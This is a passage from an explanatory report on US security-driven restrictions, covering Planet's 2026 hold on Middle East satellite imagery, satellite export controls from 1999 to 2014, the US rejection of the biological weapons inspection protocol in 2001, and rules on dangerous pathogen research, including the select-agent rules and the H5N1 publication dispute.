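The Washington Post used images released by Iran, which said they showed more than 100 successful strikes on sites controlled by the United States and its partners. The Post's reporters compared them with older Planet images and recent Copernicus ones, and concluded that they looked genuine. The reporters counted 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment damaged or destroyed at 15 US military sites, far more than officials had acknowledged. The damage became public despite Planet's hold, which made an American newspaper depend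 on images from the enemy government.

Planet had lifted the indefinite hold by early July, about three months after announcing it, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026). It restored access to about 250,000 images taken since 9 March, which showed destruction at nearly 800 Iranian military sites, as Israel National News' *Satellite photos show scope of damage to Iran* (2026) reported.

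In a New York Times opinion piece on 11 November, the analyst Ollie Ballinger and the journalist Zach Toombs wrote that Planet had only partly restored access to images of the Middle East, according to Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026). The press published a Planet picture of a Saudi airport taken on 18 September, so at least some recent images were available.

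### Security or embarrassment

Planet said it wanted to keep adversaries from using its images to attack allied personnel and civilians. American officials and members of Congress suspected that Iran might be using commercial images to choose targets. The government gave little public explanation beyond that, and the Pentagon told Reuters it did not comment on intelligence matters.

The danger was plausible, because a recent picture of an air base shows where aircraft are parked, and one taken after an attack shows whether the missile hit, which helps the attacker decide whether to fire another. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, accepted that adversaries should not be able to use commercial images for targeting. But he thought a two-week delay solved that problem, and guessed that the indefinite hold had more to do with preventing embarrassing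 revelations. Bill Greer, who used to work for Vantor's predecessor Maxar, also thought the government wanted to limit what the public could see of the war.

A longer hold might have hidden lasting damage, such as radars that Iran had destroyed and the United States had not replaced. But Iran already had pictures of much of that damage. The restrictions also covered Gaza and Lebanon. Abdel-Ghani (2026) notes in *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* that they included areas where US forces were not officially stationed. Protecting American troops is a weaker justification for withholding those images.

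The wish to avoid embarrassment does not fully explain the hold either, because the hold also concealed damage at hundreds of Iranian bases, which American officials had good reason to publicise. A request covering the whole region was simpler than deciding which images were dangerous, and officials may have cared little about what researchers and aid agencies would lose.

The critics' best evidence is that Iran had sources of satellite images outside the United States. CJR found no evidence that Iran had used images from any American company. According to the Financial Times, Iran had acquired a satellite in 2024 that a Chinese company had built and launched. Another Chinese company, MizarVision, published images of American military activity during the war, and several news organisations reported that Russia was giving Iran targeting data. In May the United States imposed sanctions on three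 Chinese companies for supplying Iran with satellite images.

Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, said that Chinese and other competitors quickly offered images of the places that American companies had stopped showing. By NOAA's reasoning in 2020, the hold should then have protected very little. Buyers may still have had to wait longer for less useful images, because no competitor photographed the region as often as Planet. Nobody has shown publicly that the hold delayed or prevented an Iranian attack.

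### A request in place of an order

A formal shutter-control order would have been subject to limits that did not apply to the request. The government cannot issue one for a Tier 1 satellite. For the other tiers, an order must cover the smallest area and last the shortest time necessary. An indefinite hold over several countries would have been hard to fit within those limits, especially after foreign companies began selling similar images.

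The government might also have had to defend an order under the First Amendment. CJR considers shutter control largely safe from such a challenge because it applies to a satellite company, not a news publisher. No court has tested that view. A satellite company could argue that it is also a publisher, and that an order not to release pictures is a prior restraint, as Bernstein argued about the licence he needed to publish his encryption code. American courts rarely let the government stop publication in advance, although they might well accept a brief order that protected troops during a battle.

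When officials ask a satellite company to withhold images but don't order it to, a news organisation has no order to challenge. Private satellite companies have no duty to release images promptly, as Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space* points out, so a newspaper cannot sue one for refusing to sell. To challenge the request, it would have to show that officials had coerced the company. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court confirmed that officials may try to persuade private companies to suppress other people's speech but may not coerce them.

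A company that depends on the government for business has a strong reason to agree to officials' requests, even without a threat. The US government is the satellite companies' largest customer, according to Ballinger, and defence and intelligence work is the fastest-growing part of Planet's business. There is no public evidence that anyone threatened Planet's contracts. Planet might have agreed because it thought the danger was real, because it wanted to please its customer, or both. Officials who make such requests do not have to meet a burden of proof or set an end date. In 2001, by contrast, the Pentagon paid for the images it kept from the public.

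Companies had restricted images before 2026. Planet and Maxar limited or delayed pictures of Gaza after the war there began in October 2023, and in May 2024 Ukraine announced an agreement with unnamed satellite companies to limit images of its territory. Nathaniel Raymond, who directs Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab, described the 2026 limits as "business as usual", except that this time the public knew about them.

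Foreign suppliers probably gained, though there are no sales figures to show how much. In 2025 the United States temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to images the US government had bought, and companies such as Vantor then saw more interest from governments that wanted their own satellite systems. Experts expected the Iran blackout to have a similar effect. Greer's non-profit, Common Space, plans a satellite for journalists and aid workers and is looking for a country outside US control to base it in.

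American companies may also face tighter rules. According to Militarnyi, the House Intelligence Committee wants defence and intelligence chiefs to draw up a new plan for regulating satellite companies that work with the government. Ballinger and Toombs warn that this could give officials more leverage over which images the companies release.

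## Communications satellites as munitions, 1999 to 2014

In March 1999 a new US law also restricted exports of the satellites themselves. It put all American satellites and their parts on the Munitions List, to stop China from learning about missiles from American engineers. The law cost American companies sales. Critics also blamed it for a steep fall in those companies' share of the world satellite market, but much of that fall probably had other causes.

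### American satellites on Chinese rockets

The Reagan administration decided in 1988 to let China launch American-built communications satellites. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger two years earlier had left satellite owners short of rockets. The House Select Committee that later investigated the Chinese launches found that the satellite operator Intelsat had chosen China's Long March rocket partly because it cost much less than Europe's Ariane. China agreed to safeguards for American technology and launched its first foreign satellite in April 1990.

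The launches posed a risk because China's rockets and missiles had much in common. China used its CSS-4 intercontinental missile as the booster for most Long March rockets, according to *China*, a Congressional Research Service chronology (Kan, 2003). Advice that made the rockets more reliable might therefore make the missile more reliable too.

Failures of China's Long March rockets destroyed American-built satellites in 1992, 1995 and February 1996. The 1996 rocket exploded while carrying an Intelsat satellite built by Loral. Chinese investigators blamed a faulty solder joint. Insurers wanted confirmation from outside China, so Loral formed a review committee that included engineers from its competitor Hughes.

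Loral said the committee had only reviewed and agreed with China's explanation, and had provided no test data. But the committee's report also named two other possible points of failure and recommended more tests. The Defense Department concluded that this advice had very likely led China to the true cause, and the Chinese launch company later revised its explanation. Most of the evidence about missiles was secret. At least three classified studies reportedly found that the episode had harmed American security.

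The New York Times reported in April 1998 that the Justice Department was investigating both companies. President Clinton had moved commercial communications satellites to the Commerce Control List in 1996. In February 1998 he approved another Loral satellite for launch in China, reportedly over the Justice Department's strong opposition. Loral's chairman was the Democratic Party's largest individual donor in 1996. The House set up a select committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, to investigate.

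In October 1998, the scandal and the continuing investigation were enough to persuade Congress to pass the law requiring the 1999 transfer. The Cox Committee approved its report more than two months later, and the public version appeared only in May 1999. Many later accounts, including the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), nevertheless say that the report led to the transfer.

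The Defense Department complained that Loral and Hughes had provided a defence service without a licence, which existing rules already prohibited. Loral agreed to a $20 million fine in 2002. In 2003, Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite-manufacturing business, agreed to pay $32 million. Brad Sherman, the Democrat who chaired the hearing published as the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Export Controls on Satellite Technology* (2009), pointed out that American companies could still insure satellites on Chinese rockets. They therefore still had a financial reason to help those rockets succeed.

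### Bolts, meetings and telephone calls

The law covered "all satellites and related items" on the Commerce list. Chao (2009) said in *Written Testimony* for the same hearing that this made even "a simple bolt" in a satellite a munition, which people involved in drafting the law had not intended. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Impacts of U.S. Export Control Policies on Science and Technology Activities* (2009) includes an example from Robert Bigelow, whose company was developing space habitats. At a launch base in Russia, it had to keep two guards day and night beside an aluminium stand that looked like an upside-down coffee table.

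A company also needed the State Department's approval before it could discuss technical details with a foreign customer, even by telephone. The Air Force Research Laboratory found that the average wait for this approval rose from 52 days in 2003 to 106 in 2006. The Defense Department monitored many of the conversations and wanted 45 days' notice of meetings overseas. One company put the cost of monitoring at more than $300,000 and feared that it could lose an international programme as a result.

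The government also had to notify Congress of large sales. Officials would not do this until the company had a signed contract, but some customers refused to sign until Congress had approved the sale. The government denied only about 1% of satellite companies' applications between 2003 and 2006, and companies lost sales mainly because of delays. The process was much the same for allies as for China.

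### "ITAR-free" satellites

Under American law, a European manufacturer that used even one controlled American component needed the US government's permission to export the finished satellite and could not launch it from China. The manufacturer could avoid both restrictions by leaving out American parts.

In the early 2000s the French company Alcatel announced that it would build an "ITAR-free" satellite, designed to avoid the US International Traffic in Arms Regulations. According to The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry*, Alcatel's share of the commercial satellite market rose from about 10% in 1998 to more than 20% in 2004. American companies told the Air Force Research Laboratory that the European Space Agency had directed European manufacturers to find suppliers outside the United States and had paid to develop competing parts.

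Some American companies adapted in the same way. One told the government that it had set up full production in France for its foreign customers. Others licensed their designs to European and Japanese companies that could sell more freely, even though this created new competitors.

### How far the American share fell

The American share of the market fell on every measure, but by widely varying amounts. The largest reported fall is in *Satellite Export Control Rules must be updated*, a press release from the Aerospace Industries Association, which lobbies for manufacturers.

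| Source | What it measured | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIA | Commercial satellites | 73% | 27% |
| The Space Review | Commercial satellite manufacturing | 83% | 50% |
| Air Force Research Laboratory | Revenue from all satellites | 63% (1996–98) | 42% (2002–06) |
| Air Force Research Laboratory | Commercial communications satellites launched | 84% (1994–98) | 65% (2002–06) |
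| Air Force Research Laboratory | Only those in geostationary orbit | 72% (1994–98) | 62% (2002–06) |

The last row is probably the fairest comparison. Geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator, are large and expensive. In the late 1990s American companies also built many small satellites for low-orbit telephone networks such as Iridium and Globalstar. These raised the American share of launches to a level that would have been hard to sustain under any export rules. Excluding them, the share fell by 10 percentage points.

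The timing is also evidence against the law being the main cause. In the Air Force Research Laboratory's revenue figures, the American share was about 63% in 1999, 52% in 2000 and 40% in 2001. It then stayed between 38% and 47% until 2006. Manufacturers record revenue at launch, which comes 20 to 30 months after the order, according to The Space Review. Customers had therefore ordered most of the satellites counted in 2000, and some of those counted in 2001, before the law took effect. Some customers may have anticipated the law, and it may have prevented a recovery, but it cannot explain the whole drop.

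The telecommunications slump after 2000 reduced orders for all manufacturers. That alone would not change any country's market share, but American manufacturers had the most to lose because they had gained the most from the boom in low-orbit networks.

European governments also supported their manufacturers by investing directly in commercial satellite work, while American support came mostly through military and civil contracts. France owned part of Alcatel, and some of the operators buying satellites were partly state-owned. European companies introduced three new standard satellite designs in the five years before the Air Force study, while American companies introduced none. Lost exports might have contributed, since they left American companies with less to spend on new designs.

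Individual contracts are better evidence of harm than the market shares. In 2003 the operator Arabsat switched from Lockheed Martin to the European company Astrium, mainly because it feared that export licensing would delay delivery. Telesat Canada also chose Astrium after tiring of the paperwork. By 2006 Chinese operators had ordered at least six satellites from European and Israeli companies since the law took effect, and none that were subject to American rules.

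### What companies said they lost

The Air Force study drew on a compulsory Commerce Department survey sent to 274 companies and business units, of which 202 replied. They reported losing $2.35 billion in sales from 2003 to 2006 because of the State Department's rules. The losses equaled about 1% of the industry's total revenue but about 17% of its actual foreign sales. The House Committee on Science and Technology warned that several companies might have counted the same lost contract, and that the figure left out sales companies had not tried to make.

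In 2008 a working group at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, concluded that the controls were harming national security. The group interviewed officials, companies and foreign governments, according to Young (2009) in *Record Testimony*. It also relied on the Air Force survey, so it did not independently confirm the losses. Young, one of the group's three chairmen, had been an executive at Lockheed Martin, and many other members came from the industry.

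The largest survey was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014). Between June 2012 and April 2013 the bureau collected 3,780 replies, including 995 from organisations that had exported space products or services under the controls since 2009. About 35% of these exporters said they had lost sales to foreign competitors because of the controls.

Companies each chose a range for their losses, and the bureau added up the low ends and the high ends to get a total of $988 million to $2 billion for 2009 to 2012. Two respondents reported more than $100 million each, so they accounted for at least a tenth of the total. Nelson, presenting the survey for the Commerce Department, put respondents' sales outside the United States at about $21.9 billion over the same four years. The reported losses equaled roughly 5% to 9% of that.

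Companies had an incentive to blame regulation for lost contracts, and the bureau did not ask foreign customers why they had bought elsewhere. But the survey showed that some companies gave up sales without being refused a licence. 336 respondents had avoided exporting items covered by the State Department's rules. One declined to sell magnets to a Canadian satellite supplier because it could not be sure the magnets were exempt from controls, even though the customer said they were.

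### Small suppliers

Small suppliers told Satellite Today (2008) that the rules threatened their survival while protecting larger suppliers. The Air Force study supports the first claim. In 2006, complying with export controls cost the lowest tier of suppliers 7.7% of their foreign sales, compared with 1.1% for the main contractors. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The First Barrier* puts smaller suppliers' average profit margin at about 5%, so they could not easily absorb the cost.

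The 2014 survey's results are less clear. Export controls were not among the ten challenges respondents mentioned most often, and larger companies mentioned these controls more than small ones did. Small companies often leave licensing to the larger companies they supply, so they may not know how many orders they lose because of the rules. The survey also found that 1,288 respondents did not use the export control system even though they made products the government might move to the Commerce list. About 93% of these respondents were small businesses.

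There is little evidence that the rules protected large American manufacturers overall, since they lost foreign orders too. Alcatel and Astrium were the clearest beneficiaries.

### What China lost and what it achieved anyway

Supporters of the controls argued that American help had already improved China's rockets. After launch failures in 1992, 1995 and 1996, China reported 28 successful launches in a row between October 1996 and October 2003. The timing fits the claim, though Chinese engineers may have solved many of the problems themselves. China's government rejected the Cox Committee's accusations in *Clumsy Distortion of the Facts* (1999).

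The supporters' best evidence is that China's commercial launch business stopped. Kan wrote in 2003 that China had launched no commercial satellites since 2000. The halt deprived China of revenue and of contact with American engineers. The 1999 law was only part of the reason, because separate sanctions over China's missile exports had also blocked sales of American satellites to China since September 2001.

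China kept launching its own satellites and developed a large communications satellite, the DFH-4, which it sold to Nigeria and Venezuela. James Lewis, writing for CEPA, a think tank, calls the Long March one of the world's most successful rockets. He adds that the United States lost a source of intelligence, because China had let dozens of American experts inspect its rockets and monitor launches.

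The chairmen of the CSIS group disagreed about whether the controls had slowed foreign space programmes. Chao told Congress that the controls might have delayed the programmes or made them more expensive. Young said the controls had accelerated them, and gave India as an example. Both could be right, since a country that loses access to American parts may fall behind for a few years and then build an industry it would not otherwise have had. The law probably delayed China's commercial launches more than its missiles or military satellites, which did not depend on foreign customers.

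### Why reversal took until 2014

Congress had moved satellites to the Munitions List by law, so the President could not move them back on his own. Bills to loosen the rules failed in 2000, 2001 and 2004. China was the main obstacle. Dana Rohrabacher, a California Republican, said at the 2009 hearing that satellite operators who asked for reform always wanted to use Chinese rockets as well. He offered to support looser rules for other countries if the industry accepted strict ones for China.

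President Obama ordered a review of export controls in August 2009, and in early 2013 the annual defence authorisation act let him take satellites off the Munitions List. The Defense Department then checked each item. An item stayed on the list if it was inherently military, or if it gave the United States a critical military or intelligence advantage and was available almost exclusively from American suppliers.

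The final rules, published in May 2014, moved commercial communications satellites and hundreds of thousands of parts to the Commerce list. Exporters could then send many items to NATO members and other close allies without individual licences. Spy satellites, missile-tracking systems, anti-satellite weapons and some sensitive components stayed on the Munitions List.

The compromise was close to the one Rohrabacher had offered. The 2013 act required the government to deny licences to export the newly moved items to China, North Korea and state sponsors of terrorism. American communications satellites were no longer classed as munitions, but they still could not be launched on Chinese rockets.

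## The rejected inspection protocol for biological weapons, 1995 to 2001

The satellite rules restricted what American companies could sell. In July 2001, by contrast, the US government used a security argument to block a draft agreement that would have let international inspectors into laboratories and drug factories. The talks collapsed, and the treaty against biological weapons still had no inspectors in December 2026.

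### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring biological weapons. It allows work on germs and toxins for peaceful or protective purposes, so a vaccine maker can legally grow bacteria that a weapons maker cannot. A government that suspects another country of cheating can raise the matter directly with that country or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union, and later Russia, had a veto.

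The Soviet Union was a founding member of the Biological Weapons Convention, yet it built cities devoted to germ weapons. Iraq began a crash programme in the late 1980s. Other countries learned the full extent of both programmes only in the 1990s, after officials defected.

In 1995 the treaty's members began negotiating a protocol, a legally binding addition to the treaty. By 2001 the chairman of the talks, Tibor Tóth, had written a 218-page compromise text. The House Committee on Government Reform's *Biological Weapons Convention Protocols* (2002), the record of a July 2001 hearing, describes the text's main parts. Each year, every government would declare its biodefence work (research on protecting people from germ attacks), its high-containment laboratories, its work with listed germs and toxins, and some of its microbial production plants.

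Inspectors from a new international organisation would visit a random selection of the declared sites. They could not take samples on these visits, and the site would decide what they saw. A government could also request a challenge investigation anywhere of a suspicious disease outbreak or a suspicious facility, declared or not, and the members would vote on whether it went ahead.

### The American case

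On 25 July 2001 the US negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that his government could not support Tóth's text, even with changes. He argued that the protocol would fail to catch cheaters and would expose American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets (USINFO, *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001).

Mahley argued that cheating would be hard to detect because almost any sizeable biological facility could do weapons work. The United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands, and they changed too often for any list to stay accurate. Governments would declare a nearly arbitrary few, and inspectors would visit a random sample of those. Most visits would be in countries with large biotechnology industries, which he thought were the least likely to be making weapons. American officials had considered the most intrusive inspections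 physically possible and concluded that even those would not produce reliable information.

Edward Lacey, a State Department verification official, had made a similar case to Congress two weeks earlier. He said that an army needs many tons of a chemical agent but only pounds of a biological one, and that a plant to make the biological agent could fit inside an ordinary building. A violator could use an undeclared site or clean up before inspectors arrived. Legal and illegal work look alike, he said, so proving a violation usually takes intelligence from someone who knows the work's purpose.

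The biodefence argument was that an enemy could combine declarations to uncover secrets. If one form identified a laboratory as a biodefence site and another showed which germs it handled, an enemy could work out what the United States was preparing for and choose a different weapon. Exempting more biodefence work from declaration would protect these secrets but also make it easier for countries that cheated to hide weapons work.

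Drug companies had a similar problem. A visitor could use a plant's capacity to infer the size of the company's market, or the layout of its equipment to learn how it kept costs down. The company could refuse to show these things, but refusing might look suspicious. A competitor or hostile government could then make a false accusation that the company could answer only by revealing more.

### The drug companies' position

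The main American drug-industry group, the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), had raised many of the same concerns. Smithson (2011), in *What does industry say on verification?*, quotes a 1998 position paper in which PhRMA warned that inspections could cost companies trade secrets, damage their reputations and add to regulation. PhRMA and two other trade groups also told the government that visits not prompted by a specific accusation would endanger research without furthering the treaty's aims.

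Mahley told Congress that officials had consulted the drug industry regularly since the talks began and had used its suggestions. In a Commerce Department presentation, *U.S. Government Concerns With A Compliance Protocol*, Brown (2021) describes a "convergence of industry and government" and says the industry's concerns remain valid.

The industry's objections were narrower than the government's, however. According to Seachrist in the trade publication BioWorld, the industry would accept extensive declarations and challenge inspections, and objected mainly to routine visits. The government rejected the whole design. Mahley also told Congress that he did not personally think drug companies should be exempt. The industry's influence therefore cannot fully explain the decision. The Defense Department had also been consulted throughout, and there is no sign that companies wrote the government's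 case for it, as AT&T did in 1953.

### Trial visits and the allies' reply

There was little evidence from real inspections. Brown describes one American practice visit, to a government-owned facility. The visitors found it "almost impossible" to show that nobody had done, was doing or would do weapons work there. They also became more suspicious of areas they could not enter, even when their hosts offered other ways to answer their questions. Both findings support Mahley's position. But the visitors learned only limited proprietary information, which weakens the argument about trade secrets, though a drug factory might have had more to lose.

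By July 2001 the government had run no official trial inspection at an American drug company. Mahley explained that companies did not want their competitors to learn the results. Some industry experts were more optimistic than their trade groups. CSIS brought together senior industry scientists and managers to plan trial inspections, building on earlier work by industry experts who thought inspectors could monitor the treaty without exposing trade or defence secrets (CSIS 2004). The Stimson Center's *The Pivotal Importance of a Technically Sound BWC Monitoring Protocol* describes a study, based on sessions with 35 experts, that called for thorough testing before any agreement and warned that a protocol with unreliable methods could weaken the ban.

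Lacey testified that no administration since 1992 had expected a protocol to make the treaty verifiable, and that the goal had been to make governments' activities more transparent. This weakened the government's case, because it had rejected the text partly for not improving verification, a standard it had never expected any protocol to meet.

James Leonard, who had led the American delegation that negotiated the 1972 treaty, agreed that the protocol could not reliably detect a secret programme. But he thought it would still deter some governments, because a cheat could never rule out a defector revealing a site and prompting an investigation. He cited Iraq, where UN inspectors found far more material for growing microbes than the country needed. Iraqi officials attributed the excess to a zero accidentally added to the order. Those inspectors had much greater powers than the protocol would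 have provided, because Iraq had just lost a war. Leonard's argument is a good defence of challenge investigations but a weaker one of random visits.

More than 40 delegations, including all 15 members of the European Union, wanted to finish the negotiations using Tóth's text. Britain and Japan, which also had large drug industries, disagreed with Washington. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, called the US decision a "huge mistake". Leonard said that nothing in the draft would impair defences against biological weapons, and even Lacey thought its safeguards would protect the United States from frivolous inspections. But the power to refuse inspectors access would have protected cheats as well as honest companies, and the allies had no solution to this problem.

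The talks might have failed even if the United States had not rejected the protocol. Some countries wanted it to end separate export controls on biological materials and equipment, which the United States would not accept. Leonard thought those countries would give way only if the United States clearly wanted an agreement.

### The secret biodefence projects

*U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001) revealed three secret biodefence projects six weeks after Mahley's speech. The CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, without a fuse. The Pentagon had built a small germ factory in Nevada from parts sold commercially, and it planned to produce a modified anthrax strain to test the vaccine it gave soldiers. The bomb and factory tests used harmless substitutes for germs.

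Officials told Miller and colleagues that keeping such projects secret was a significant reason for rejecting the protocol. *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* (Brugger, 2001) reports that the Pentagon's spokeswoman, Victoria Clarke, denied any connection but said the protocol would have made biodefence very hard.

The Nevada factory showed how easily someone could build a small plant from ordinary equipment, which supported the argument that inspectors would struggle to find cheaters. But the projects also gave the government a reason for secrecy that Mahley had not mentioned, because its own officials disagreed about whether the bomb was legal. One State Department official argued that the treaty banned even a partial model of a weapon, while CIA lawyers considered the work defensive. The White House learned of the bomb project only after it had started, and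 the Pentagon never told the White House about the factory.

Inspections might have exposed American vulnerabilities, but they might also have forced the government to defend work it had barely reviewed. Leonard called the research "foolish, but not illegal" and said the government should have done it openly. A European official told Brugger that other countries would now find it easier to pass off questionable work as biodefence.

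### Why chemical inspections succeeded

Four years earlier, in April 1997, the Senate had approved the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened American chemical plants to international inspections. The main chemical-industry group had helped negotiators design the inspections and campaigned for ratification, although its members had trade secrets too.

Chemicals are easier to monitor than biological agents. The chemical weapons treaty lists the relevant chemicals, and inspectors can compare a plant's records with the amounts it makes and stores. Mahley pointed out that the ingredients of chemical weapons are toxic and corrosive, so companies make them in a limited number of recognisable plants. For some common chemicals, inspections apply only to plants that make more than 30 tonnes. Such limits are of little use for living organisms. An article published by IDSA (2024), an Indian defence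 institute, quotes a warning from the protocol talks that microbes could multiply past a permitted amount "within a matter of hours".

The chemical and drug industries also had different incentives. The chemical treaty restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that have not joined, so American companies would have lost customers if the Senate had rejected it. Drug companies faced no comparable loss, because Tóth's text would only have let a later conference consider banning biological exports to countries outside the protocol. The United States opposed even that because it thought such a ban would violate the 1972 treaty.

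Political leadership also mattered. Leonard recalled that George H. W. Bush had gone to Geneva to tell negotiators he wanted a chemical weapons treaty. According to Mahley, the Clinton administration left the biological protocol to relatively junior officials, who could not make the Defense, Commerce and Energy departments accept compromises.

Biology was a good reason to expect a weaker inspection system, but America's allies faced the same technical limits and still wanted the protocol. The size of the American biodefence programme and George W. Bush's distrust of treaties probably explain more of the disagreement than biology does. In 2001, his administration also rejected the Kyoto climate agreement and prepared to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

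### The treaty since 2001

It is hard to tell whether the rejection protected security. It kept inspectors out of American biodefence laboratories, but also out of Russian ones, which Leonard considered the most dangerous source of weapons expertise. American drug companies avoided routine visits but gained no obvious advantage over their European rivals, which avoided the visits too.

Some governments have since opened sites voluntarily. Germany invited other members to its main military medical biodefence facility in 2016, according to the EU Non-Proliferation Consortium's *Increasing transparency in biodefence*. The visit suggests that governments can safely show outsiders some defence work, but a government with something to hide need not invite anyone.

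The International Science Council's *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) describes the traditional approach of listing germs and inspecting facilities as increasingly inadequate, because biotechnology and AI have changed the threat.

In 2022 the treaty's members set up a working group to strengthen it, with compliance and verification among the group's seven topics. The United States seemed to change its position on 23 September 2025, when President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the treaty with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) urged governments to use the political opening rather than analyse the proposal's details.

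The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) reports that the administration published no plan and submitted no paper to the December 2025 talks. At a lunchtime event in Geneva, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno said AI could help governments complete their voluntary reports, flag worrying research and "possibly support eventual verification measures". He did not explain how AI would determine whether a laboratory's work was peaceful, a problem Lacey had considered almost insoluble in 2001.

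*The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (Guthrie, 2026) reports that delegates had provisionally agreed on 90.6% of the working group's draft report by 18 August 2026. Any government can still withdraw its consent if the group does not agree on the whole text. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the section on verification. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) adds that governments remained deeply divided over controls on transferring biological materials and technology, which were also disputed in the earlier talks.

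The group scheduled its last session for 7 to 11 December 2026 and is due to report to a review conference in 2027. The draft discussed in December 2025 would set up another working group to develop verification measures, which might be legally binding, but it would not create inspectors. The chairman warned in August that decisions the 2027 conference could not put into effect immediately might have to wait for the next conference, in 2032.

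## Research on dangerous pathogens, 2001 to 2026

In 2001 the US government refused to let international inspectors into its laboratories, but it still had to decide how far to restrict dangerous biological research at home. Until the 1990s it had mostly treated such research as a safety problem that scientists could manage themselves.

### Asilomar

In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to discuss a new method of combining DNA from different organisms. Leading biologists had already asked colleagues to postpone some of the experiments because nobody knew how risky they were. The participants agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for experiments judged riskier. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines based on this approach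 and made them a condition of its grants.

The organisers left biological weapons off the agenda so that the meeting could concentrate on accidents. The resulting system was based on the assumption that people in the laboratory wanted to avoid doing harm. It had lasted a long time when NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed, in August 2026, replacing the guidelines with a policy that covers all biological hazards.

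### The select-agent rules

Congress started to worry about deliberate misuse after a man with links to white supremacists bought plague bacteria by mail in 1995. A law passed the next year required the health department to list the most dangerous germs and toxins, known as select agents, and to regulate their transfer, according to *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation*. A laboratory that already had a listed germ and never shipped it did not have to register.

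In autumn 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to news organisations and two senators, killing five people. Congress responded with two laws. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 barred several groups from handling select agents, including people with serious criminal convictions and most citizens of countries that the United States considers sponsors of terrorism. The Bioterrorism Act of 2002 required every laboratory that held select agents to register, and everyone with access to them to pass an FBI check.

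The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the Army's main biodefence laboratory, who killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A National Research Council committee found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the government already trusted the attacker with anthrax, and restrictions on outsiders would not have stopped him. Better records of who held which strains might have helped investigators find him sooner.

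Many scientists expected the new rules to drive people out of the field. Dias and colleagues tested this in 2010 by counting research papers on anthrax and the Ebola virus before and after 2002, and dividing them by the research money awarded. For comparison they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common hospital bacterium that the rules did not cover. *Pathogen Security*, a later review, gives their results:

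| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not regulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

The cost per paper rose even where the rules did not apply. After adjustment for that increase, it rose about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola.

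Even these adjusted figures probably overstate how much the rules hindered research. Funding for biodefence rose sharply after the anthrax letters, but a new project can take years to produce a paper. Some of the money may also have gone to developing vaccines and drugs, which yields fewer papers per dollar than basic research. Dias and colleagues, who called their own data soft, did not account for the kind of research funded.

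The total number of papers on both organisms rose after 2002, so the rules did not shut the field down. Dias and colleagues found no sign that the work had become concentrated in a few institutions that could afford to comply, though they had expected this too. However, more researchers left the field than before, and there was no such increase among *Klebsiella* researchers.

### The bird flu papers

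The select-agent rules controlled who could hold a pathogen but not what scientists published about it. Under a 1985 presidential directive, the government was supposed to either classify the results of federally funded basic research or leave them unrestricted.

In 2011 two teams funded by NIH submitted papers on H5N1 bird flu to *Science* and *Nature*. Ron Fouchier led one at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Both teams had produced viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. H5N1 seldom infected people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it.

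In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government on research others could misuse, recommended publishing the main findings without the details that would let someone repeat the work. The board had never asked for this before, and it had no power to enforce its advice. Its members feared that a hostile government or terrorist group could use the methods. Fouchier and Kawaoka replied that other scientists needed the details to recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. Thirty-nine flu researchers announced a 60-day halt to such experiments in January 2012, but the halt lasted a year.

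The board reversed itself in March 2012. After reading revised versions of the papers and hearing a classified briefing, its members voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Fouchier had made clear that his virus was less deadly to ferrets than early reports suggested. Nobody had found a workable way to give the missing details only to scientists who needed them. American export law made this harder, because its exemption for fundamental research might not cover withheld results. Michael Osterholm, one of the six who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained that officials had arranged the meeting to get the outcome they wanted.

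The request to withhold details probably came too late to keep much secret. Fouchier had already described his results at a conference, and drafts of both papers had circulated among reviewers and colleagues. If the work was too dangerous to publish, objections should have come before it was funded, and American policy soon moved toward review at that stage.

### A licence to publish

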